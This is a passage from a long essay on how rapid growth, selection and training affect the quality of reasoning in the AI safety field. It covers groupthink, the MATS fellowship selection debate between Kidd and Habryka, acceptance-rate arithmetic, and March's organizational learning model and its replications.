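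People who leave can also keep arguing. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His resignation post had more than 115 million views. Benton planned to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. In Hirschman's terms, each of them both left and complained. If the two doubters in the five-person example keep talking to the other three, the average confidence across all five stays at 48%, even though the average inside the group rises to 67%. Resignations could therefore make opinion inside a company more uniform while the wider field stays as divided as it was.

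### People who stop listening

Some doubters never join. The economist Philip Trammell describes how this happens in his essay *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* Someone hears an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the world's best use of philanthropic money and talent. They lose interest if the first argument seems weak. Otherwise, they look further and raise an objection, and a believer replies with a second argument. How strong each argument seems to someone depends partly on how good it is and partly on chance. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening are believers.

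Suppose the case for a claim has ten steps, each step convinces 90% of the people who hear it, whatever they thought of the others, and people stop at the first step they reject. If 1,000 people hear the first step, 387 will reach the tenth (1,000 × 0.9⁹) and 349 will accept it. Although the other 651 rejected a step, believers can truthfully say that 90% of people who know the whole case agree with it. They can also tell a skeptic who rejects any particular step that 90% of the people who considered that step accepted it.

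The claim could still be true. The numbers would be the same if all ten arguments were good and 651 people had each misjudged one and stopped listening. Agreement among the people who know a subject best is weak evidence unless we know how they came to study it. A better test would be to pay a random group of capable people to study the whole case, even if they thought the first argument was poor, and then ask for their opinions.

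In AI safety, the benefit of newcomers may therefore depend on how they arrive. Someone who reads LessWrong for a year before applying for a job has had many chances to lose interest. A statistician who takes a job at a safety organization because it pays well has had fewer such chances, and is more likely to have a doubt that regular readers don't share. People who fear dilution worry about recruits who come mainly for money or a career, but on Trammell's account some of those recruits could be unusually useful critics.

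### Groupthink

Members who have doubts but stay may keep quiet. The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in 1972 from studies of American foreign policy. His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when President Kennedy's advisers supported a plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba. Cuban forces defeated the exiles within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who had opposed the plan in private, later regretted saying so little in the meetings.

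Janis thought groupthink was most likely in a close-knit group that is under stress, hears little outside opinion, and has a leader who favors one option from the start. Members with doubts see no one else objecting and conclude that they are alone. Their silence then has the same effect on others, so a group can appear unanimous even if most of its members are unsure. One of the remedies Janis recommended was to invite outside experts to meetings and encourage them to challenge the members' views.

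Experiments have supported only parts of the theory. In a 1977 study by the psychologist Matie Flowers, teams whose leader welcomed every opinion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leader pushed a favorite. Whether the team members already knew one another made little difference. The study suggests that how a group is led may matter more than how close-knit it is.

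A group can also overcome groupthink without replacing its members. Many of the same advisers helped Kennedy through the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, which Janis considered a success. By then Kennedy had begun skipping some meetings so that advisers would speak more freely. A reader commenting on *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* quoted a newspaper article on how American intelligence agencies reassessed Iran's nuclear program in 2007. The agencies had stopped pressing analysts for unanimous conclusions and set up "red teams" to look for weaknesses in their assessment. New information about the program also contributed to the agencies' revised view.

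### The "frozen in place" argument

After FTX collapsed, a common complaint among effective altruists was that the movement's reasoning had got worse as it grew. The EA Forum post *Smuggled assumptions in "declining epistemic quality"* argues that this complaint assumes that it is easy to tell who reasons well, that good reasoners usually agree with one another, and that a small group of them will achieve more than a larger, less careful one.

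If a group assumes that good reasoners agree, its mistakes could be very hard to correct. A newcomer who disagrees will look like a poor reasoner, so members can dismiss the objection and also treat it as evidence that standards are falling. A commenter on the post warned that an insular, homogeneous and unwelcoming group risks having its false beliefs "frozen in place", while one that welcomes people with different skills and backgrounds is more likely to hear them challenged.

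In the comments, the post's author offered FTX as an example. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had impressed leading effective altruists with quick, elaborate arguments that the author believed would not have worked on ordinary people. Others replied that about a million people had put money into FTX, and that journalists and professional investors had admired him too. The author answered that most of those people were speculating. The example is still weak support for newcomers as a remedy, because if so many outsiders trusted Bankman-Fried, adding more of them to the movement might not have exposed him.

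Another commenter defended the idea that good reasoners tend to agree by citing a theorem of the mathematician Robert Aumann. It shows that two rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Agreement within a group is therefore not necessarily groupthink. But someone else pointed out that the theorem requires shared prior beliefs, which people do not have about AI risk. When people start from different beliefs and all reach the same conclusion, the cause may be good evidence, social pressure or the departure of everyone who disagreed, and the theorem doesn't help determine which.

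The most forceful reply came from someone whose comment the post had criticized. They complained that the post had left out a passage of the comment that answered the criticism, and wrote that their immediate emotional reaction was "Eternal September has arrived". The omission was a small failure of steelmanning in a post that criticized how other members argue, though the post's author conceded that the quotation was perhaps too selective.

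The same critic objected to treating the problem as one of who joins. If two equally intelligent and thoughtful groups entered different communities, one in physics and the other in multi-level marketing, where sellers earn money partly by recruiting other sellers, they would end up reasoning very differently. If norms matter this much, newcomers would mostly pick up a community's habits of reasoning, whether good or bad, and could not be relied on to fix a community whose norms discourage criticism.

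### Newcomers who agree, and newcomers nobody hears

The five-person example assumed that the newcomers were doubtful. If they join at 70% and 80% instead, the group's average rises from 67% to 70%, and growth increases the overconfidence it was supposed to reduce. This could easily happen in a field where mentors choose applicants who share their assumptions, or where most applicants have read and liked the same essays. One commenter on *Smuggled assumptions* thought the risk of insularity was overrated because effective altruism was growing relatively fast, but growth reduces that risk only if the new people don't already think like the old ones.

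Even newcomers who doubt a claim may not change anyone's mind about it. In the original example, the average fell to 54% because the two people who joined were less confident. The three veterans still put the claim's probability at 50%, 70% and 80%. If the group makes decisions by vote, the newcomers' doubts count at once. If a few senior members decide what to fund or publish, those decisions stay the same until a newcomer persuades one of them.

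The lower average may also be less accurate, because if the claim is true, the two newcomers have moved the group away from the truth. A biologist debating evolution gains little from hearing a beginner's doubts for the hundredth time, and has less time left for the unusual objection that might be right. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued that a science makes progress only once its members can take a large body of shared knowledge for granted and no longer have to explain themselves to outsiders. Yudkowsky saw "a core of truth" in this. A reader noted that excluding dissenters helps a group move faster, but in the wrong direction if the group is wrong.

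New members usually have the least influence, too. One commenter on *Smuggled assumptions* answered the "frozen in place" warning by arguing that newcomers should expect most of their proposals to be bad until they learn why the group does things as it does. As they earn respect, the group will listen to them more. This is sensible advice for most organizations, but it means people gain influence at about the time they have absorbed the group's beliefs, when they may have lost the doubts that would have made them useful. James March's model of organizational learning formalizes this problem. In the model, an organization can benefit from new people who have not yet learned its beliefs.

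Bengio's history shows that a person can hear criticism for years without acting on it. He writes that he played down colleagues' warnings that they were building something unsafe, because he needed to believe otherwise to keep doing work he loved. The critics were already in his field, and he knew their arguments. He changed course after the release of ChatGPT convinced him that AI was much further along than he had assumed. The earlier warnings may still have helped, because without them he might have drawn a different conclusion from ChatGPT.

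Established experts from other fields may have a better chance than beginners of correcting a closed group. They already have reputations and can return to their old colleagues, so they risk less by annoying their new ones. But this also makes it easy for them to give up and leave, and the group then loses the critics it most needed.

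## The view that selection and training matter more than speed

People who put selection and training first think AI safety could double in size without harm if it chose and trained newcomers well, and that even a small intake could do damage if it were badly chosen. They can also question the assumption, used in the arithmetic of dilution, that each experienced member brings one newcomer up to standard every two years. Someone who already reasons carefully needs less teaching, and a well-designed program can teach more people in the same time.

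MATS is a good test case because it publishes unusually detailed data about itself, and its leader has publicly defended its methods against a well-informed critic.

### How MATS admits and teaches fellows

In May 2023, MATS published a reply by its co-lead, Ryan Kidd, to critics of "mass movement building" in AI safety. One criticism was that such programs were "diluting the field's epistemics" by bringing in people who were naive or too deferential. These are nearly opposite faults, since a naive recruit ignores what experienced researchers think and a deferential one accepts all of it.

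Kidd's defense against naivety was mostly about admission. Applicants had to answer complex questions about AI safety and know roughly as much as someone who had finished the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and in places where people already discussed AI safety. It also paid much less than an industry internship, which Kidd considered a useful barrier to entry.

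His defense against deference relied on teaching. A month into the in-person program, each fellow had to submit a written research plan that named a threat model, a specific account of how AI could cause harm, and explained how the project would help prevent that harm. Bob, the imaginary researcher in Wentworth's essay, would have had to explain how his small results on debate would help, and someone could then have pointed out that they wouldn't.

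MATS invited seminar speakers with opposing views and mixed fellows from different research groups in housing and discussion groups. Fellows could switch mentors, and several did. Support staff kept their help separate from evaluation, so fellows could raise problems that they would have hidden from a mentor. The program's advice was to "download but don't defer," which meant learning how a mentor sees the problem without accepting that view just because the mentor holds it.

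These methods are sensible, but Kidd described them in his reply without showing that they worked. He thought it helped that fellows spent far more time with one another than with their mentors, because this encouraged them to question assumptions. The same arrangement would worry people who fear dilution, because it means newcomers learn mainly from one another. Advertising to people who already follow AI safety also misses many of the doubters who, in Trammell's account, stopped listening early.

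The published measures of what fellows learned are mostly their own ratings, which overconfidence could easily inflate. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that fellows' self-rated understanding of the main alignment agendas rose by an average of 1.75 points on a ten-point scale. One participant suspected the program had reduced theirs by making them concentrate on a few areas and read less widely. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that fellows in the next cohort thought their research taste, or sense of which problems are worth pursuing, had improved by 1.35 points out of ten.

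### The exchange between Kidd and Habryka

The argument resumed in November 2025 under *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), a LessWrong post that discussed how to make the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. That would take annual growth of 33% to 78%. In the earlier example, the culture began to decay once growth passed 50% a year, so it would survive the lower rate but not the higher one.

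Kidd wrote that he did not really understand the worry about dilution. If outreach attracted many weak candidates, he wrote, grantmakers and programs such as MATS could enforce high standards. Forums could moderate more strictly or change how readers' votes affect which posts people see. As a last resort, funders could slow the field's growth. He added that most smart people work on something else, so a larger field might have better researchers on average. He called the post "a lot of hot takes" and disclosed a conflict of interest, since he heads an organization that trains newcomers.

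Habryka answered, "No, you can't." He was describing adversarial selection, in which rising money and prestige attract applicants who learn to look like what selectors want. He expected people the field turned away to feel they deserved its resources and to become its adversaries. Almost every sign of talent would become less reliable as they tried to get in. In the worst case, organized groups would try to worsen the field's judgment so that it would admit them. His example was elite universities, which face pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

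He also compared grant and program applications to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". In that market, buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. If selectors can't recognize the best candidates, those candidates may similarly go to places that can.

Kidd conceded that he might be naive about how easily selectors can adjust their standards. But he felt little pressure from rejected applicants, and he said the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. This astonished Habryka, who thought it was "very very obvious" that the median participant had become worse over the last few cohorts. Habryka saw Kidd's opposite impression as a sign of the problem, because applicants try hardest to impress the people who run MATS.

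That reply is hard to answer. If Kidd had agreed that quality was falling, his agreement would have supported Habryka's view, and when he disagreed, Habryka concluded that applicants had fooled Kidd. Habryka may still be right, but testing his suspicion requires evidence from someone applicants had no reason to impress.

Kidd reported that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). It accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Kidd also said that mentors' ratings of fellows, fellows' job placements and their scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, had all "consistently increased".

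Habryka replied that his theory predicted more applicants per place, and that a rising acceptance rate would have counted against it. He guessed that mentors' ratings had gone up because more of the mentors now wanted little besides skill in machine learning, which MATS had learned to find. Kidd called this "basically correct" but considered this focus a strength. He said that most of the technical mentors whom Habryka rated highly cared mainly about research ability and thought people could learn strategy on the job. Habryka agreed that people often could, but was gloomy about recruiting those who did not seem to care deeply about the danger.

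By then the two disagreed less about how MATS had changed than about whether the change was good. Kidd acknowledged that a smaller share of fellows were now strong "Connectors", MATS's name for people who link theory with experiments to open new lines of research, though their number had generally grown with the program. The larger number is encouraging if a field's judgment depends on a few original thinkers, but the smaller share matters more if newcomers mostly pick up habits from the people around them.

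### What acceptance rates and ratings can show

An acceptance rate depends on who applies and how carefully the program chooses. Suppose a program has 100 places. In its first year 300 people apply, of whom 100 are strong, meaning they have both technical skill and good judgment. Its tests pass 90% of the strong applicants and 5% of the others, so 90 of the 100 people it admits are strong. A few years later 2,000 people apply, of whom 200 are strong, and the program picks 100 at random from those who pass.

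| Situation | Strong applicants who pass | Others who pass | Acceptance rate | Strong share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90 of 100 | 10 of 200 | 33% | 90% |
| Later, same tests | 180 of 200 | 90 of 1,800 | 5% | 67% |
| Later, others learn to pass | 180 of 200 | 360 of 1,800 | 5% | 33% |
| Later, stricter tests | 100 of 200 | 9 of 1,800 | 5% | 92% |

The acceptance rate is 5% in all three later cases, but the share of strong fellows ranges from a third to more than nine-tenths. If a fraction *s* of applicants are strong, and the tests pass a fraction *p* of the strong applicants and *q* of the others, the strong share of those who pass is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*). Both men were in effect arguing about *q*, which can't be inferred from the acceptance rate.

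Average ratings can also mislead. Suppose ten mentors who value judgment rate their fellows 7.0 out of 10 on average. Three years later, the same mentors give an average of 6.5, and 40 new mentors who value coding give an average of 8.0. The overall average has risen to 7.7, although the original mentors think their fellows have become worse.

MATS has since analyzed its own records and found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in each of the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The ratings show no sign of the decline that Habryka thought was obvious, or of the consistent rise that Kidd claimed, though his claim might hold for earlier cohorts. Each rating had four parts, but most of the variation came from a single overall impression, so the ratings can barely separate a fellow's judgment from the quality of their code.

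CodeSignal scores predicted which applicants would get in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated those admitted. Part of the reason may be that most of those admitted had scored well, leaving little variation to compare. Even so, rising scores are weak evidence of better fellows, and the analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. All the information in the applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, so selection is noisy even when nobody is trying to game it.

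The current process may be easier to game. For summer 2026, a language model did the first screen by scoring applicants' materials against written criteria, and about 600 people advanced to review by the research groups. Anyone who can guess the criteria can ask another language model to write materials that meet them. Later checks, which MATS says include reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, are harder to fake. But references may favor insiders. Referees from AI safety organizations were more strongly linked to selection than other kinds of referee, yet they added little to predictions of how well a fellow would do.

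Habryka asked for better evidence, such as each mentor's ratings over time. Following the same mentors would remove the effect of new mentors with different tastes, though a mentor's own standards can change. MATS could reduce that problem by asking mentors to grade research plans from 2023 and 2026 with names and dates removed.

Kidd proposed a long-term comparison of several programs. SPAR, a part-time remote program, had recently accepted about 300 people, three times as many as MATS, and he would bet that their average research impact was much lower. He admitted that other differences between the programs could skew the comparison. MATS is more selective, so its alumni might do better even if it taught them nothing. A fairer test would follow the 63 or so people on the waiting list for summer 2026, alongside fellows who had similar scores and got in. To assess judgment, researchers would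 have to record both groups' forecasts and check them years later, as well as count papers and jobs.

No such study appears to exist. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, but relies on their own opinions of how much the program helped them. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) covers MATS, SPAR and two other programs, but it compares the subjects of their projects.

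### Whether fellows understand the danger

Habryka claimed that half of the fellows finishing MATS "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. He said their eyes glazed over when he talked about strategy. Kidd thought this was wrong, based on his own experience. He agreed that fellows now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, and he approved of the change. MATS had repeatedly offered strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people engaged with them. Fellows could therefore still encounter the opposing views that Kidd described in 2023, but many did not take every chance to argue about them.

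A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* who took part in both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts gave a more mixed account. A few people in 2025 seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it, and in a poll a significant minority had apparently pre-ordered Yudkowsky's new book. The commenter guessed that quality had gone down slightly, and said the 2023 cohort had more very impressive people but also more "very incompetent" ones. If that is right, tighter selection may have removed both extremes, and this could hurt a field that depends on its best thinkers even if the average fellow improved.

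Someone else suggested a harmless explanation. People who had worried about AI for years joined the first cohorts, which left fewer of them to apply later. The typical fellow would then know less about the subject even if MATS had never lowered its standards.

The participant who had attended twice proposed a test without internet access, with questions such as why training might give an AI a drive to seek power. The test would be easy to run and would show what fellows know. But it would work only if skeptics who explained the argument well could pass even if they then rejected it. Otherwise MATS would be selecting for agreement, and applicants would soon learn which answers to give.

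One mentor thought that caring about existential risk was the wrong thing to look for, and preferred people who wanted to understand very deeply how intelligence works. But most projects at a recent MATS poster session had looked "shallow" to the mentor. The mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, which produced little except some blog posts, but believed it had led to deeper thinking later. Fellows today have a reason to avoid spending their time this way, because a finished project does more for their careers, even when a mentor wants them to think. The mentor had started choosing fellows who seemed happy to go without a finished project.

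Habryka replied that he had been describing the people he would hire for his own organization. He felt less strongly about the field as a whole, and said he could become excited about a program devoted to understanding the nature of intelligence.

An applicant without a technical background supported part of the mentor's complaint, describing a struggle to find any mentor who would make room for open-ended thinking. Another commenter thought fellows skipped the strategy sessions because they were competing for funding to continue after the program. Kidd answered that 75% of the previous cohort had received a six-month extension, so the pressure might not be great. The extension gives most fellows more time, but they still need something to show their next employer.

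### People the selectors turn away, and people who choose the selectors

Even if MATS chose perfectly, it would choose only a small part of the community, and the applicants it rejects can still post on LessWrong or join a local group. A commenter who raised Eternal September argued that people need good peers to develop intellectually, and that an influx of weaker members into local groups would harm future applicants before they reached MATS. Filtering also takes skilled people's time, and selectors who must reject more applicants will overlook more good ones.

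Another commenter was willing to accept a "trust penalty", meaning that a much larger field would contain some schemers who made it harder to judge everyone else. Investment banks and consulting firms seem to cope with plenty of applicants who say what recruiters want to hear. But a trading firm soon finds out whether a new trader makes money. An AI safety organization may wait years to learn whether a researcher's judgment was good, so it has fewer chances to correct a bad choice.

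The selectors can also share a mistake. One critic complained that MATS had removed nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in alignment. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, and that MATS had relied on a committee of experts and feedback from past fellows. He acknowledged that choosing the committee "necessarily entails some bias", and said MATS deliberately included people who disagreed. The critic called the original comment low-effort and praised MATS as the best-run organization they had encountered, but maintained that relying on a committee did not excuse choosing the wrong research. If most experts in a field are wrong about which problems matter, a committee of them will probably choose mentors who share the error, and better selection will make it harder to correct.

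### Bergal's case for training more people

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) argues that many researchers would do more good by bringing others into the field. Bergal is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funds MATS and many similar programs. In 2023 the foundation asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Each could name four influences. A quarter named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours, compared with 11% for Yudkowsky's writing and 4% for LessWrong.

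Many people therefore first learned the field's habits from other students, long before a program like MATS could select them. The survey is rough evidence. The foundation found some respondents through groups it funds, most of the influences dated from 2020 to 2022, and the survey asked what had changed people's careers, which may differ from what taught them to reason.

Bergal thinks that programs and events can have a sizable effect on careers without being exceptionally good. If she is right, a mediocre program can recruit effectively while teaching poor habits. She accepts that such work can misrepresent important ideas or give influence to people who make the field worse. She expects most of it to be very positive when "thoughtful, high-context individuals" run it, so her optimism depends on choosing those people well. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said in a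 statement supporting her that researchers should spend more of their time on this work. That would raise the number of newcomers the field can teach.

In the comments, Habryka said that some of this work was predictably very good and some predictably very bad. He judged it roughly by the jobs it leads to. He favored training that puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand AI accurately, and distrusted training that puts them where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves. On this view, a fellow could learn at MATS to question a mentor's assumptions and then lose the habit under an employer who punishes it. By Kidd's count, about 22% of MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, so most alumni face other incentives, including those of the foundations and universities that pay them.

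## March's model of how new members change what an organization knows

Newcomers can improve what a group knows even when they know less than its existing members. The organization theorist James March showed how this could happen in a computer model of a small organization (*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, 1991). Other researchers have since copied, extended and corrected the model.

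March was interested in the balance between exploration, which means trying new possibilities, and exploitation, which means refining and using what people already know. An organization needs both, but they compete for the same time and money. Exploitation usually produces results sooner and more reliably, so organizations that learn from experience tend to drift toward it. People can become so skilled at an inferior method that they never practice a better one for long enough to benefit. If Wentworth is right about AI debate, this happened to Bob, the imaginary researcher whose small results kept him funded.

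Teaching newcomers what an organization believes is a form of exploitation. It spreads useful knowledge quickly, but it also reduces the differences of opinion that could have shown where the organization was wrong.

### How the model works

The model represents reality as 30 dimensions, each with a random value of +1 or −1. Each of the organization's 50 members starts with a random belief about every dimension, which can be +1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The average member therefore starts out right about ten dimensions, wrong about ten and undecided about ten.

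The organization also has a code, a set of accepted beliefs that members learn from and that changes in response to their beliefs. In a company, the code would include rules and standard procedures. In AI safety, it might be the ideas that most people in the field take for granted. The code starts at 0 on every dimension.

Four probabilities determine what happens in each period.

| Parameter | Meaning |
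|---|---|
| *p*₁ (socialization) | The chance that a member adopts the code's belief on a dimension where the two differ |
| *p*₂ (learning by the code) | How readily the code adopts the majority belief of better-informed members |
| *p*₃ (turnover) | The chance that a member leaves and a recruit with random beliefs takes their place |
| *p*₄ (turbulence) | The chance that a dimension of reality flips from +1 to −1 or back |

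Members learn only from the code, not by observing reality or directly from one another. Knowledge can still improve because the code learns only from members who are right about more dimensions of reality than it is. The model does not explain how the organization identifies these members.

On any dimension, *k* is the number of better-informed members who differ from the code minus the number who do not. If *k* is positive, according to a footnote in which March gives the exact rule, the code stays unchanged for that period with probability

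(1 − *p*₂)^*k*.

Suppose seven members have more accurate beliefs than the code, and five of them disagree with it on one dimension. Then *k* = 5 − 2 = 3. If *p*₂ = 0.5, the code's belief on that dimension changes with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. If only four of the seven disagree, *k* is 1 and the probability of a change falls to 0.5. If three disagree, they are in the minority and the code stays the same. Better-informed members are wrong about many things, so some of their mistakes also enter the code.

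Chance has a large effect on any single run, so March ran each simulation 80 times and averaged the results.

### How long a newcomer's dissent lasts

Suppose a newcomer correctly disagrees with the code. If *p*₁ = 0.1, the newcomer has a 0.9 chance of keeping the belief each period and a 0.9² = 0.81 chance of keeping it for two, and gives it up after ten periods on average. If *p*₁ = 0.9, the chance of keeping it for two periods is 0.1² = 0.01, and the newcomer gives it up after just over one period on average.

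How long the belief lasts matters because newcomers rarely know enough at first for the code to learn from them. If the code is right on 20 dimensions and wrong on ten, a newcomer with random beliefs will be right on ten on average, and has less than one chance in 20,000 of being right on more dimensions than the code. Newcomers become useful later, when they have learned most of what the code gets right but have kept a few correct beliefs of their own. The table follows one newcomer through this process, assuming the code does not change.

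| Original differences from the code that remain | Dimensions right, on average | Chance of knowing more than the code | Periods to get there if *p*₁ = 0.1 | Periods to get there if *p*₁ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | under 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 17 | 4% | 11 | under 1 |
| 10% | 19 | 9% | 22 | 1 |
| 1% | 19.9 | 3% | 44 | 2 |

A slow learner takes more than 30 periods to get from the second row to the last, while a fast learner takes about two, so the fast learner's correct beliefs have much less time to reach the code.

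One newcomer can be enough to correct the code. If all the other members agree with the code about everything, none of them is more accurate than it is, so they have no influence over it. A newcomer who is right about one more dimension than the code then makes *k* equal to 1, and the code changes to the correct belief with probability *p*₂ in each period. Everyone else can then learn that belief from the code.

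As a real example, March quotes the scientist Michael Polanyi, who believed he would never have conceived one of his theories if he had known more about recent physics. Polanyi wrote that his ignorance of the "powerful, false objections" to his ideas had protected them. But he was recalling a success, and most people who don't know the objections to their ideas are probably wrong.

### Slow learners, recruits and a changing world

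If nobody leaves and reality stays the same, the members and the code eventually hold the same beliefs, some of them false, and learning stops. Faster learning brings agreement sooner but often leaves them with fewer correct beliefs. March got by far the best results when members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them. When members learned quickly, the organization did better if the code learned slowly. This is probably because a code that learns quickly adopts some early mistakes, which fast-learning members then copy before anyone can correct them.

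March also found that groups mixing fast learners (*p*₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (*p*₁ = 0.1) ended up knowing more than groups in which everyone learned at the mixed groups' average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvements to the code, but the fast learners gained most of the benefit because they quickly adopted those improvements. This gives individuals little reason to learn slowly. A MATS fellow who adopts a mentor's views within a week may seem better informed than one who is still arguing about them, even if the field needs some people who keep arguing.

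Turnover is another way to maintain disagreement. In March's model, it always lowered the average member's knowledge, since recruits know less than the people they replace. After 20 periods, moderate turnover had improved the code if members learned the code quickly, but more turnover made it worse if they learned slowly.

The table's figures for a newcomer suggest why. When *p*₃ = 0.1, nine in ten fast learners stay for the one period they need to reach their most useful stage. Slow learners need 22 periods, and only one in ten stays that long. An organization that teaches slowly already has plenty of disagreement, so replacing its members mostly removes people before they reach that stage.

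The benefit of turnover comes from the diversity of the recruits. Long-serving members know more, but the organization's code already contains most of what they know. They also gain the most when other people leave, because they stay long enough to learn what the recruits contribute. March expected them to seek secure positions for themselves and to try to deny them to others.

Turnover mattered most when reality changed. With *p*₄ = 0.02, each dimension has a 2% chance of flipping in each period, so about three of the 30 change every five periods. Once all the members agree with the code, nobody holds a different belief that could turn out to fit the new reality. If a code that has stopped learning starts with a fraction *a* of its beliefs correct, the fraction still correct after *t* periods is, on average,

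½ + (*a* − ½) × 0.96^*t*.

A code that starts 80% right is 63% right after 20 periods and 54% right after 50, and eventually does no better than chance. In March's simulation without turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first and then fell to chance. With a turnover rate of *p*₃ = 0.1, the organization kept a moderate level of knowledge throughout.

A turnover rate of 0.1 means the average member stays ten periods. The model doesn't specify how long a period lasts, so a rate of 10% per period doesn't imply that a field should replace a tenth of its researchers every year.

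### Recruits who already agree

The recruits in these simulations have random beliefs, and the code does not affect who joins. March warned that turnover would be much less useful if recruits were already close to the code. He does not report a simulation of this, but the arithmetic for a single newcomer gives a rough idea of how close recruits can be before this becomes a problem.

A recruit who has dropped 90% of their differences with the code before arriving starts in the third row of the table, where the chance of knowing more than the code is highest. Someone who has dropped 99% has only a third of that chance, and someone who agrees with the code about everything has none. By this reasoning, MATS did little harm by expecting applicants to know the material in an introductory course, but selecting people who agree with nearly all of that material would do much more harm.

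The calculation assumes that each recruit keeps a random set of disagreements. Real applicants who have read the same essays may all share the same few objections, or may have kept only those that mentors find reasonable. Either would make them less useful than the table suggests.

Another model in March's article gives a different reason to value variety. In it, organizations compete to come first, and unpredictable results help more as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival's results average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while one organization's average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. That organization beats a single rival 41% of the time. Against 100 rivals, it comes first about 7% of the time, compared with about 1% if every organization had the same chance.

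A research field might resemble this contest if its success depends on its best idea. Tighter selection at MATS would then do more harm than good if it removed the best fellows along with the worst.

### Replications that changed the conclusions

Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, extended the model using March's original program. He ran each simulation for 200 periods and scored knowledge from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match with reality). When reality stayed the same, the best turnover rate was only about 1% per period, and it raised knowledge by about 0.08 on average. When reality changed, the best rate raised knowledge by about 0.42, because organizations without turnover ended up knowing almost nothing. Very high turnover was always harmful.

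Rodan also found that slow socialization stops being an advantage once enough newcomers are arriving. In an unchanging world, slow socialization worked best when turnover was below 0.3% per period, and fast socialization worked best when it was above 3%. In a changing world, those thresholds were 0.1% and 10%. At high turnover, the organization has more variety than it can use, and its main problem is passing on what it already knows. This gives some support to the worry about dilution, because an organization with many newcomers does better if it can teach them quickly.

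The choice of who could influence the code also mattered. Rodan let the organization choose some of these people for their long service instead of their knowledge. In an unchanging world this did little harm at first, because members who had stayed longer usually knew more. If the world was changing, knowledge fell steadily as seniority counted for more. When seniority was the only criterion, the organization learned nothing.

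In some runs, members could also experiment by changing a belief at random. This helped most when they could change any belief, and very little when they could change only beliefs about matters on which the code had no position. A community that encourages open debate about unsettled questions may therefore still miss its most important errors if they concern questions it considers settled.

Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018) challenged the original results more seriously in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*. They rebuilt the model from March's description and ran each simulation 10,000 times, without turnover. They first confirmed that a group of mostly slow learners ends up knowing more than a group of mostly fast learners (just over 80% versus about 70%). Then they replaced 15% of each member's starting beliefs with false ones. The slow group now reached only about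 17%, while the fast group reached about 35%.

In the original model, true and false beliefs are equally common at the start, so members' mistakes tend to cancel out. After the change, about 28% of beliefs were true and 43% were false. The code begins with no beliefs, so nearly every member has more correct beliefs than the code, and it adopts whatever most of them believe. After two periods, it held true beliefs on 7% of the dimensions and false beliefs on 84%. Members who kept learning from this code lost some of their initial correct beliefs. Chanda and colleagues explain that slow groups took longer to reach agreement, so their members had more time to absorb the code's errors.

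The advantage switched from slow to fast learning when roughly 10% of beliefs had been replaced, leaving 30% true and 40% false. In larger organizations, the switch came with even fewer false beliefs. Newcomers can therefore help a group that learns slowly if their mistakes are unrelated, but they can mislead it if they share a misconception, and having more of them makes this worse. People who come to AI safety after seeing the same film or news story could easily share a misconception.

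Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, also report that March's original program does not fully match its published description. The article itself is inconsistent about how knowledge is scored. It defines knowledge as the proportion of reality that the code gets right, so chance alone would eventually give a score of about one half, but it reports a decline to 0. That would make sense if wrong beliefs counted as −1, as they do in Rodan's version. According to Chanda and colleagues, removing the undocumented steps changed the numbers only slightly, so the main results do not seem to depend on them.

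The evidence so far comes from simulations. *Corporate Hierarchy and Organizational Learning*, published in 2022, tests March's ideas at Motorola. It uses 24 years of company directories to track who joined and left, and patents to measure inventions that combine existing ideas in new ways. Departures encouraged such inventions more than arrivals did, and departures of corporate staff mattered more than departures from the business units. The study attributes this partly to corporate staff's greater power to change the code.

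If that holds elsewhere, newcomers may change little as long as the people who set an organization's direction stay. AI safety has grown mainly by adding people, so its beliefs could change slowly even with many newcomers. But Motorola is only one company, and patents measure invention, not the accuracy of beliefs. The people who left may also have differed from those who stayed in ways the directories do not record.

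### Whether less communication helps

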